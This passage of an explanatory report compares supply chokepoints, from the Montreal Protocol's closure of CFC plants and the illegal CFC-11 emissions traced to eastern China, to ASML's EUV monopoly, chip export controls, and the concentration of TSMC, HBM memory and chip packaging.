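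Some of the plants were also small. TEAP lists fourteen Chinese factories, spread over twelve provinces and province-level regions, that dismantled CFC equipment under a 1999 closure plan. Their combined capacity was about 22,600 tonnes a year. DuPont's American plants made more than seven times as much in 1986. The largest of the fourteen, Shandong Dongyue, dismantled a line with a capacity of 5,000 tonnes a year, and three had a capacity of only 500 tonnes each. If each factory was a separate firm, the HHI for this group was about 1,200, a third of the American figure for 1986. The plan may have closed smaller plants first, so the index for the whole Chinese industry could have been higher.

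Global Policy Forum reports that thirty-one plants making CFCs or halons in China had shut before the final closures. The industry was more concentrated in India than in China. Trellis names India's top four producers as Chemplast Sanmar, Gujarat Fluorochemicals, Mafatlal Industries and SRF.

The substitutes were harder to copy because they were patented and more difficult to make. DuPont filed a patent on a process for HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFC-12, in 1980. According to Seidel and colleagues, several Indian producers later looked into licensing an HFC process from a multinational company. They could pay an extremely high fee, become the minority partner in a joint venture, or accept limits on their exports, and they turned down all three. Production in Article 5 countries began to build up only around 2005, after the first patents had expired and about fifteen years after ICI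 and DuPont opened their plants. By 2015 these countries made about half the world's HFC-134a.

### What the treaty offered newcomers

The ten-year delay gave Article 5 countries a lot of room to expand. At the qualifying limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, China's 1.1 billion people could have used about 330,000 tonnes a year, as much as all American producers made in 1986. India could have used more than 200,000 tonnes. If both had reached those levels, they would have offset about half of the cuts made elsewhere.

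Later rules based each country's production ceiling on its output from 1995 to 1997 and imposed a freeze in 1999. CFC-11 production in Article 5 countries peaked at 46,000 tonnes in 1997, the last baseline year. Some producers may have raised output to secure a higher ceiling, though demand was growing anyway.

Article 4 of the Protocol restricted trade with non-members to discourage countries from staying outside the treaty. It banned imports of CFCs from non-members and provided for bans on imports of their products containing CFCs. These bans were a serious threat to anyone planning to export refrigerators, but less of one to producers with a large home market, and China and India had two of the largest. The restrictions also could not stop a country from building plants with technology it already had.

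Neither country joined the Montreal Protocol when its ban on imports from non-members took effect. China joined in 1991 and India by the end of 1992, after the parties had agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays for phase-outs in Article 5 countries. The timing suggests that the money mattered more than the trade restrictions, but it doesn't rule out that the restrictions also influenced them, since a ban on exports to non-members was approaching.

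The parties also let industrialised countries produce extra CFCs for developing countries because, the EPA explains, they did not want developing countries to spend scarce money on CFC factories. The allowance was 10 per cent of each producing country's baseline, rising to 15 per cent once that country had phased out CFCs for its own use. Fifteen per cent of 1986 output, which was about a million tonnes, would be 150,000 tonnes a year, more than all Article 5 countries made in the mid-1990s.

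Actual production was far below that ceiling, but the market was still oversupplied with CFCs. By 1999 the parties worried that low CFC prices were making it hard for alternatives to compete. At a meeting in Beijing, they based the allowance on what each country had actually exported and set a schedule to end it on 1 January 2010. One European plant kept producing CFCs until 2009. The treaty had kept some of the old producers in business, which left fewer customers for potential newcomers but also slowed the switch away from CFCs.

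### Paying for closure

In 1999 the Multilateral Fund approved $150 million for China to stop making CFCs. Several accounts give India's figure as $82 million but differ on the date. Business Standard reported on 5 June 1999 that the two sides had settled the amount, while Seidel and colleagues date the project's approval to 2000. Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000) adds that India would receive the money over ten years.

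These sums were modest. At 1980s prices, $150 million equaled about two years of sales at China's baseline output. The Fund spent $275 million on closing CFC production in five Article 5 countries, less than half of what DuPont earned from CFC sales in a single year. The plants were cheap to buy out because compensation depended mainly on lost profits and early retirement of equipment, and CFCs were an old, low-margin product made in plants that were cheap to build.

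In return for the money, each government agreed to yearly production limits, and the Fund could withhold or reduce payments if a country exceeded them. China's limit was 25,300 tonnes in 2004, 13,500 in 2006, 3,200 in 2009 and zero in 2010. The World Bank supervised both agreements, and independent auditors checked production and the dismantling of plants. Under the Fund's rules, inspectors had to confirm that a factory's reactor, distillation towers, storage tanks and control equipment had been dismantled and made unusable. India had eighteen months after closing a plant to destroy its key components.

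According to the World Bank (2013), China closed its CFC and halon production capacity nearly three years ahead of schedule, which puts the closure in 2007. India agreed in 2008 to make no more than 690 tonnes of CFCs, mainly for asthma inhalers, and to end production by 1 August of that year. Small exemptions for inhalers continued, and countries reported making a total of 359 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2010 and 142 tonnes in 2014.

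By then almost nobody could legally make CFCs, because quotas had favoured existing producers and the Fund had bought out the newcomers. Legal production was even more concentrated than it had originally been. But the knowledge and much of the equipment remained. A plant that makes HCFC-22 can switch to CFC-11 in about a week, by emptying the system and restarting with carbon tetrachloride in place of chloroform. Both agreements therefore required an annual list of HCFC plants and audits to check that none had gone back to making CFCs. In 2017 China had thirty-two HCFC-22 production lines, which made an average of 20,000 tonnes each.

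The Fund also tried to avoid paying twice. India's agreement ruled out further money for closing a CFC plant that had converted to HCFCs, even if the parties later changed the treaty. That rule was disputed once the parties decided to phase out HCFCs faster. China's HCFC closure agreement was worth $385 million over seventeen years, more than twice as much as its CFC agreement.

### The return of CFC-11

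Natural processes destroy about 2 per cent of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year. If the amount in the air falls more slowly than that, someone must still be releasing it. Scientists can estimate how much from a simple balance:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ × e^(−1/τ) + E

Here Aₙ is the amount in the atmosphere in one year, E is the emissions over the following year, and τ is the gas's average lifetime, about 52 years. The lifetime is highly uncertain, with a range of 43 to 67 years, and a shorter lifetime implies higher emissions. A sudden change in emissions is easier to establish than their exact level, because an error in the lifetime affects the estimates before and after the change in much the same way.

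In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000) after 2012. Emissions had averaged about 54,000 tonnes a year over the previous decade, mostly from old foam and equipment. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat says that the decline in the gas's atmospheric concentration slowed by about half. Reported production was almost zero at the time, so the researchers suspected that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

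TEAP concluded that factories had probably gone back to using new CFC-11 in closed-cell foam, the rigid kind used for insulation. A leaking stockpile would have had to be implausibly large to explain the emissions, and storing it for years would have cost more than it was worth. Old insulating foam does release CFC-11, especially when people break it up, but demolition practices would have had to change around the world within about two years.

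The Montreal Protocol had helped create the demand for CFC-11. Many foam makers had replaced it with HCFC-141b, and from 2013 the phase-out of HCFCs made HCFC-141b harder to get and more expensive. Sellers were offering CFC-11 at $2,200 a tonne, and foam makers could switch back with only small changes to their recipes.

Illegal production was probably much larger than the rise in emissions, because most of the gas stays in the foam. TEAP estimates that for every 1,000 tonnes released during manufacture, at least 3,000 tonnes stay in the product. At that ratio, 13,000 tonnes of emissions would require at least 52,000 tonnes of production. The panel's fuller model gives between 40,000 and 70,000 tonnes a year, comparable to China's total legal CFC output in the mid-1990s.

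#### Tracing the source

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to locate part of the increase. These stations record pollution often enough for researchers to trace its source with a computer model of the winds. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. This rise, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces, made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, an article by members of the team in Dialogue Earth, says the results strongly suggested a violation of the Protocol.

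The source of the rest of the increase was unknown. Other regions with good coverage showed no significant rise, but large parts of the world had no suitable stations. The unexplained emissions could have come from elsewhere in China or from another country.

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, investigated the Chinese foam industry in 2018 and found illegal production and widespread use of CFC-11. EIA's *Plugging the Gaps in the Ozone Treaty* gives this as the source of the emissions that scientists had detected over east Asia. The investigation connected the gas to a particular industry, which air measurements alone could not do, but it can't show each factory's share of the total.

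The scale of the plants is still unclear. Drawing on EIA and *New York Times* investigations, TEAP described a very simple factory that could make between 100 and 2,000 tonnes a year. It would work in batches under manual control, take its ingredients from drums and cylinders, and sell a low-grade product suitable only for foam. The equipment would cost little and the operator could rent the premises. Making 40,000 tonnes would take at least twenty such plants, and possibly several hundred.

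TEAP doubted that plants this small could account for everything. It also thought a large HCFC-22 plant was an unlikely source, even though one could make 20,000 tonnes or more, because auditors were already monitoring such plants. The panel had first argued that large foam suppliers would not risk their reputations by using CFC-11, but it later deleted the remark and cited Volkswagen and Enron as reasons to doubt it.

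#### China's response

China told the treaty's experts in 2019 that it had met its obligations, and submitted a survey of foam production and the gases that manufacturers used. Consumption of HCFC-141b had fallen from 63,570 tonnes in 2011 to 34,202 in 2015, while foam output had grown by 17 per cent. According to the survey, manufacturers had made up the difference with hydrocarbons and other legal substitutes. But the figures came largely from reported consumption and sales, so they were unlikely to reveal an illegal trade.

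The Chinese government also carried out inspections. EIA (2021) describes official reports of an illegal CFC-11 production site and sixteen businesses using the gas. Officials visited all sixteen carbon tetrachloride producers and installed equipment to track their production and sales in real time. China also announced six laboratories to test foam and proposed heavier penalties.

The inspections found much less than TEAP's estimate implied. Some producers may have shut down before officials arrived or escaped detection, and the estimate may be too high. In any case, the focus on carbon tetrachloride makes sense. Hu Jianxin of Peking University had recommended it in Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*. A small CFC plant is easy to hide, but it needs more than a tonne of carbon tetrachloride for every tonne of gas it makes, and officials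 had only sixteen legal producers of the chemical to watch.

The supply of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, was the nearest thing to a chokepoint, though an imperfect one. The Montreal Protocol exempts chemicals used as raw materials from its production limits, so companies can legally make large quantities of carbon tetrachloride. The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) estimated that up to 305,000 tonnes might have been available worldwide in 2016 beyond existing local commitments, and that only China had enough spare carbon tetrachloride capacity to supply large-scale CFC-11 production. Because suppliers were concentrated, governments could monitor their sales, but could not close them without disrupting the rest of the chemical industry.

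#### The fall in emissions

Emissions fell quickly after the discovery. The global total for 2019 was about 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes, according to measurements published in 2021. That was 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes less than in 2018 and close to the average for 2008 to 2012. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat says that emissions from eastern China also declined substantially between 2017 and 2019, and that the global total later dropped well below its earlier level. The timing fits China's crackdown, although publicity alone may have persuaded some producers to stop.

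Several years of illegal production had already done damage. EIA, drawing on WMO's *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021), puts the CFC-11 released between 2012 and 2019 at 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. The range is wide, probably in part because nobody knows exactly how much old foam and equipment would have leaked anyway. EIA (2021) noted that the amount still trapped in products was also unknown. New insulation made with CFC-11 will keep releasing it long after the factories have stopped.

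Even the date when illegal production began is uncertain. TEAP's estimates of emissions from old products in 2012 ranged from 22,000 to 44,500 tonnes, while the estimate from atmospheric measurements was about 51,000. Products may have leaked faster than the panel assumed, or some illegal production may have begun before the increase that scientists noticed.

More than five years passed between the rise in emissions and its publication, and it took researchers another year to trace part of the rise to two provinces. The treaty did not require countries to report emissions, so the rise did not appear in their official reports. Atmospheric measurements could reveal it because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and there was almost no legal production left to mask the new emissions. Tracing the source also depended on two stations being downwind of the factories. In a region without monitoring,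 emissions from the same plants might have shown up only as an unexplained rise in the global total.

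## ASML and the machines that print advanced chips

The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so the HHI for these machines is 10,000. Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* says each one weighs about 180 tonnes and is the size of a school bus. The average machine sold for more than €200 million in 2025. By contrast, the illegal CFC-11 plants in China needed little more than rented premises, drums of raw material and cheap equipment.

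### How an EUV machine works

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. To make each layer, the chip factory, or fab, deposits a material, coats it with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, develops it, and etches away the material left uncovered. Repeating these steps until the chips are finished can take up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. Lithography is the projection step, and it determines how small the features on a chip can be. Engineers estimate the limit with a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

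CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, and k₁ depends on the process. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and reach an NA of 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion. EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33. If k₁ is 0.3 in both cases, the smallest feature is about 43 nanometres with DUV and 12 with EUV. ASML's newest EUV machines, called High-NA, have an NA of 0.55, which brings it down to about 7. (These are real dimensions. Names such as "7-nanometre chip" are labels for a generation of technology.)

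The machine makes its 13.5-nanometre light from tin, because no ordinary lamp can supply enough light at that wavelength. A nozzle shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber. One laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a second, much stronger pulse turns the disc into a plasma so hot that it gives off EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it into the rest of the machine.

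Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the whole light path in a vacuum. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, only a few nanometres thick, but reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰) remains.

The first mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask, a mirror that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Further mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer, while the mask and wafer move in step so that the beam scans across both. The machine then moves to the next chip and repeats the exposure. ASML's current standard model can process 220 wafers an hour. The company's finance chief says that at this precision, a change of a thousandth of a degree may have huge implications.

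### Why it took decades

Researchers in Japan and the United States began projecting patterns with this kind of light in the 1980s. ASML delivered its first experimental machines in 2006 and its first for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. The light source caused much of the delay. The mirrors lose so much light that a weak source requires long exposures, which made the early machines far too slow for a commercial fab. ASML says that a 1,000-watt source it demonstrated in April 2025 built on 25 years of engineering.

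Money was another obstacle. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, three of the largest chipmakers, bought shares in ASML and helped pay for its research. A year later ASML bought Cymer, the American company developing the light source. Nikon, an established Japanese maker of lithography machines, also worked on EUV but gave up. The High-NA version took ASML almost ten years, and the company doesn't expect it to start supporting high-volume production until 2027. In 2025 ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development and had more than 16,000 people working in that area.

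### The companies that supply ASML

ASML designs and assembles the machines, but about 80 per cent of the cost of materials goes to outside suppliers. Around 900 of these suppliers provide parts for its products, and many parts have only one source. Carl Zeiss SMT, in Germany, is the sole supplier of the mirrors and other optics, and its capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML tells investors that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss ended the relationship or stopped production for a long period. Trumpf, also German, supplies the high-power lasers that hit the tin.

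A rival would therefore have to replace several suppliers, each of which took decades to develop its part. Zeiss also has an exclusive arrangement with ASML, so a newcomer could not order mirrors from it. For CFC makers, the nearest equivalent to the mirrors was carbon tetrachloride, which many chemical companies produced as an unavoidable byproduct.

ASML's dependence on foreign suppliers also gives other governments some leverage. Germany could block exports of the optics and lasers, and the United States could block exports of American parts. China also has some leverage, because the machines contain magnets that may need its rare earths. China restricted exports of these materials in 2025, then suspended the restrictions for a year in a trade deal with the United States. ASML had been preparing since early 2024 and reported no material effect on customers.

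### Shipments, prices and customers

ASML reported the following figures for its last two full years:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 44 | 48 |
| DUV machines | 374 | 279 |
| Total net sales | €28.3bn | €32.7bn |
| Share of sales to China | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| Share of sales to Taiwan | 15.4% | 25.5% |
| Share of sales to South Korea | 22.7% | 25.0% |

Four of the 48 EUV machines in 2025 were High-NA models. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts EUV system sales at €11.6 billion, which gives an average of about €242 million each. The same figures imply an average of about €43 million for a DUV machine. The Multilateral Fund spent roughly the average price of one EUV machine, before adjusting for inflation, on closing CFC production in five countries. ASML's management said in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* that EUV prices rose in 2025 largely because the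 new standard model handles 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor.

The buyers are almost as concentrated as the supply. ASML's largest customer accounted for 23.9 per cent of sales in 2025, and its two largest for 38 per cent. ASML does not name them alongside these figures, but the largest is almost certainly TSMC, because that customer's share of sales rose along with Taiwan's. China's share has kept falling, to 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* in the Hindustan Times.

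### Older machines and the rest of the fab

DUV machines still print most of the layers in a typical chip, and advanced fabs use them alongside EUV. ASML competes in DUV with two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon. Its lead is widest in immersion machines, where Nikon is its only established rival and sells far fewer. Canon mainly sells simpler machines for less demanding layers.

A fab also needs equipment that ASML does not make. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research are leading suppliers of the machines that deposit and etch layers. KLA, also American, leads in inspection, and Japan's Tokyo Electron dominates the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film and develop it. Some of these companies compete with one another, so none has a position quite like ASML's in EUV, but all four are based in the United States or Japan. If those two countries and the Netherlands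 agree on a limit, anyone building an advanced fab elsewhere will have few other suppliers.

### How governments have used the chokepoint

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML says it has never shipped one there. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had asked the company whether a machine might have reached China. ASML denied that one had, and the Commerce Department would not say whether it had evidence.

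Chinese chipmakers responded to the 2019 decision by buying DUV machines, which they could still get. To make features smaller than one DUV exposure allows, a fab can expose the same layer several times with different masks, but this is slower and leaves more room for error. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40 per cent of the resulting chips are usable, compared with the usual 80. At those rates, a fab has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of good chips. Chipmakers have still used the method to make AI processors for the Chinese company Huawei.

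The controls then expanded to DUV. In 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000 series and above. That October the United States restricted two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained American parts. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reports that Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and that ASML struggled to get licences from both governments. In September 2024 the Dutch took over licensing for both models and copied the relevant American wording.

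China protested the Dutch export controls, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the national security case for them was "getting harder and harder" to make, as quoted in Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*. The Netherlands still extended the controls to certain measuring and inspection equipment in January 2025, and the European Union adopted some of the Dutch controls that November.

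The limits came one at a time, which gave buyers a chance to stock up. Chinese firms accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. Two Chinese memory makers have stored enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

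### The dispute over servicing

A ban on new sales would not affect the machines already in China. ASML estimates that about 95 per cent of the lithography machines it sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and it plans to support one model, which dates from the early 1990s, until at least 2035. But the machines need spare parts, software updates and skilled engineers, and ASML has around 10,000 customer support staff worldwide. IO+ says yields in Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance.

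American lawmakers want to use that dependence. In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would extend the restrictions to more DUV machines and require licences for repairs, updates and other services at designated Chinese fabs. Its policy would be to refuse those licences. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), the Senate version would allow 150 days for negotiations with allies, and up to 90 more under certain conditions. If the talks failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose its own restrictions on foreign equipment. According to IO+, the advocacy group FDD Action, which supports the bill, considers DUV lithography the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control.

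The Dutch government has rejected the bill as a breach of sovereignty and prefers to decide on licences case by case. *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies must agree on controls and not have them imposed. Critics also warn that a service ban could backfire, because Chinese companies could hire ASML's local engineers, take the machines apart and learn to copy them. Under new Chinese decrees, foreign companies could face penalties for breaking contracts to comply with sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey both US and Chinese law.

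Estimates of the cost to ASML vary because they include different losses. IO+ puts it at $1 billion to $1.5 billion for service revenue alone, and up to $9 billion for all Chinese sales at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. On 2025 sales that would be about €4.7 billion, far more than the service revenue, so he was presumably also counting lost machine sales.

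In early December 2026 Congress was still deciding whether to add the bill to the annual defence act, which almost always passes. For now, the Netherlands bans EUV sales to China and requires licences to export immersion machines there. The United States restricts sales to listed Chinese companies and limits the help Americans can give advanced Chinese fabs. Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, but the bill's sponsors want it to go further too.

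### Comparison with a CFC plant

About eighteen independent companies made CFCs in 1981, and later entrants could build plants from ordinary steel. ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and no newcomer could match it within a few years, however much it spent. The machines are also easier to count, because 48 a year go to a few well-known customers.

Because there are so few machines, even one missing machine would matter. A machine running at 220 wafers an hour for 80 per cent of a year could process about 77,000 wafers if each needed 20 EUV exposures. At 30 usable AI processors per wafer, that would be 2.3 million processors. A fab without ASML's help would make far fewer, but one smuggled machine could still undermine an EUV ban much more than one small CFC plant outside the Montreal Protocol's controls could undermine that treaty.

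CFCs were themselves the hazard, whereas an EUV machine is several steps away from any dangerous AI system. It prints processors for phones and laptops as well as AI accelerators. Broad limits on DUV would affect even more industries. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are used in cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

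The export controls also differ from the Montreal Protocol in purpose. The protocol's parties cut their own output, whereas the controls deny machines to one country while ASML expands production for everyone else. At the end of 2025 ASML had €38.8 billion in unfilled orders. It would resist a limit on total output much more strongly, because EUV machines brought in about 35 per cent of its revenue in 2025, before counting the income from servicing them, while CFCs brought in 2 per cent of DuPont's in 1987.

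### Whether denial speeds up a replacement

Dassen argued in October 2026 that further restrictions would make China develop competing technology faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but some evidence supports him. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Chinese fabs have more reason to try an inferior local machine if they may lose access to the foreign one.

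Those figures cover all kinds of equipment, much of it easier to make than lithography machines. Some of the increase would also have happened without export controls, because China's industrial policy already favoured domestic suppliers. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the MATCH Act, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. If he is right, continuing to sell to China would only delay the same outcome.

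The other reply is that a replacement will take a long time. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had led the development of a Chinese EUV prototype. ASML needed twelve years to get from its first experimental machines to high-volume manufacturing. A follower may be quicker because it knows which approach works, but it also has to replace Zeiss, Trumpf and hundreds of other suppliers.

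Losing sales to China could also weaken ASML's research, since Chinese customers paid it about €9.5 billion in 2025, twice its research budget. Sales to China fell by about €700 million that year, but so far other buyers have more than made up the difference, and ASML's total sales rose by €4.4 billion.

The argument that bans speed up the development of a replacement is stronger for DUV than for EUV. DUV technology is older, Nikon has shown that a second company can make immersion machines, and Chinese engineers have hundreds of ASML's to study. A ban on servicing would hurt Chinese fabs sooner than a ban on new sales, but it would also give them their strongest reason yet to take those machines apart.

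## TSMC, the memory makers and chip packaging

TSMC, almost certainly ASML's largest customer, makes chips that other companies design. An AI accelerator combines a processor from an advanced foundry with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a package that wires them together. TSMC makes most of the processors and does most of the packaging, and three other companies make nearly all the HBM.

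### What a foundry does

A designer such as Nvidia or Apple sends the foundry a digital plan of a chip, and the foundry makes and tests the chip. Because a foundry serves many designers, it can spread the cost of a factory, or fab, over more chips than any one designer would need. Each new generation of its manufacturing process, called a node, fits more transistors into the same area. The newest nodes in volume production are 3 and 2 nanometres.

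Few companies can afford to keep up with TSMC. Its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives a capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion for the year, about a hundred times DuPont's annual CFC sales in the 1980s, before adjusting for inflation. The chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new technology now takes five to seven years to develop, equip and bring to high volume. Customers can't switch foundries quickly either, because they have to design for one company's process and run test chips on it.

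Much of the work goes into yield, the share of chips that function. A speck of dust or a slight error in any of hundreds of steps can ruin a chip. If defects land at random, the yield is roughly:

Y = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90 per cent of phone chips with an area of one square centimetre would work, but only 45 per cent of AI processors with an area of eight square centimetres. If a newcomer had 0.3 defects per square centimetre, only 9 per cent of its AI processors would work. Designers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts. Engineers reduce defects by tracing faults across many wafers, so the foundry with the most orders learns the most. A rival can't buy this knowledge along with the machines. Samsung has EUV machines and decades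 of experience, yet its foundry business is still concentrating on the yield of its 2-nanometre process, according to Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share*.

Unlike CFCs, advanced chips are very profitable. TSMC had a gross margin of 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, so other companies have a strong incentive to compete with it. They have still taken little of its business, which is stronger evidence of an entry barrier than TSMC's market share alone.

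### Two different market shares

TSMC took 72.5 per cent of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent, and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent. The market is becoming more concentrated, as TSMC's share was 64.4 per cent in 2024 and 69.9 per cent in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). TSMC also earned 79 per cent of the revenue that the ten largest foundries added in the second quarter of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*.

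These percentages cover every kind of chip that foundries make, including cheap ones for cars and power supplies. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is higher, often quoted as about 90 per cent. Sastry and colleagues gave that figure for nodes of 10 nanometres and below, but it dates from 2020.

Revenue figures allow a rough update. TSMC earned $40.2 billion in the second quarter, and nodes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 77 per cent of its wafer revenue. Applying that percentage to all its revenue gives about $31 billion, a slight overestimate because the total includes packaging and other services. Samsung's foundry business earned $3.26 billion from all nodes, and SMIC earned about $3 billion. The other large foundries don't make chips this advanced. Even if Samsung and SMIC had made only advanced chips, TSMC would have had about 83 per cent of advanced-chip revenue. SMIC in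 particular earns much of its revenue from older technology, so 90 per cent is still plausible. The calculation excludes Intel because it mostly makes chips for itself.

Customers want more chips than TSMC can make. On TSMC's July call, an analyst assumed that demand for 3 nanometres and below was 30 to 50 per cent above supply, and asked whether the true gap was larger. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". He also said he could not simply add up his customers' forecasts, because they were all aggressive. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple take most of TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip unit has recently gained a larger allocation at 3 nanometres. During such a shortage, TSMC's allocation decisions partly determine how many accelerators each designer can sell.

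### High-bandwidth memory

An accelerator can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows the gap by stacking chips of DRAM, the usual working memory of a computer, connecting them with thousands of vertical wires and placing the stack beside the processor. The stacks are hard to make because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, about 89 per cent of the stacks will work.

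Three companies supply nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives their shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50, 33 and 18 per cent, which add up to 101 because of rounding. The index is:

HHI = 50² + 33² + 18² ≈ 3,900

American CFC production had an index of about 3,500 in 1986. But HBM is a world market, so it is better compared with the world CFC industry, whose index could not have been above 2,500. The index for foundries of all kinds is about 5,350, and TSMC accounts for more than 5,200 of that.

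The HBM index was about 4,800 a year earlier, when SK Hynix had 64 per cent. No new supplier entered in the meantime. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* explains that prices for the current generation, HBM3E, fell while its successor was late, which hurt SK Hynix most because it sold the most HBM. Revenue shares can therefore change considerably even when the same companies are able to make the product. China's CXMT had 10 per cent of all DRAM sales that quarter but does not appear among the HBM suppliers.

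The shortage has been most obvious in ordinary DRAM. In the second quarter, the market was almost five times as large as a year before, mainly because of higher prices. It grew another 24.5 per cent in the third quarter, to over $192.6 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter, even though long-term agreements capped prices for nearly half of purchases. Ordinary DRAM and HBM are made in the same kind of fab, so a memory maker that can charge more for ordinary DRAM has less reason to make HBM. Counterpoint expects HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027 as a result.

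SK Hynix's chief executive expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. A supplier that wants its customers to sign long contracts has an interest in saying this, and memory makers have often built too much when prices were high. But current prices leave little doubt that there is a shortage, and a new fab takes years to build and fill.

### Packaging

TSMC's main packaging method for accelerators is called Chip on Wafer on Substrate (CoWoS). The processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring, and the interposer sits on a larger base that connects it to the circuit board. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator has two large processor chips and eight HBM stacks in one package. If assembly fails, all of those parts may be lost.

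Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and outside estimates differ. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* gives more than 130,000 and 200,000 for the same years. The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts demand of about 180,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

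If the capacity figures are for the end of each year and growth is steady, both pairs imply average capacity of roughly 165,000 wafers a month in 2027, about 8 per cent below demand. DIGITIMES also expects TSMC to package 85.8 per cent of the 26 million high-end accelerators sold that year, or about ten per wafer. At that rate, the shortfall would mean nearly two million fewer accelerators. This estimate is rough because some of the wafers go to other processors and customers may be asking for more than they need.

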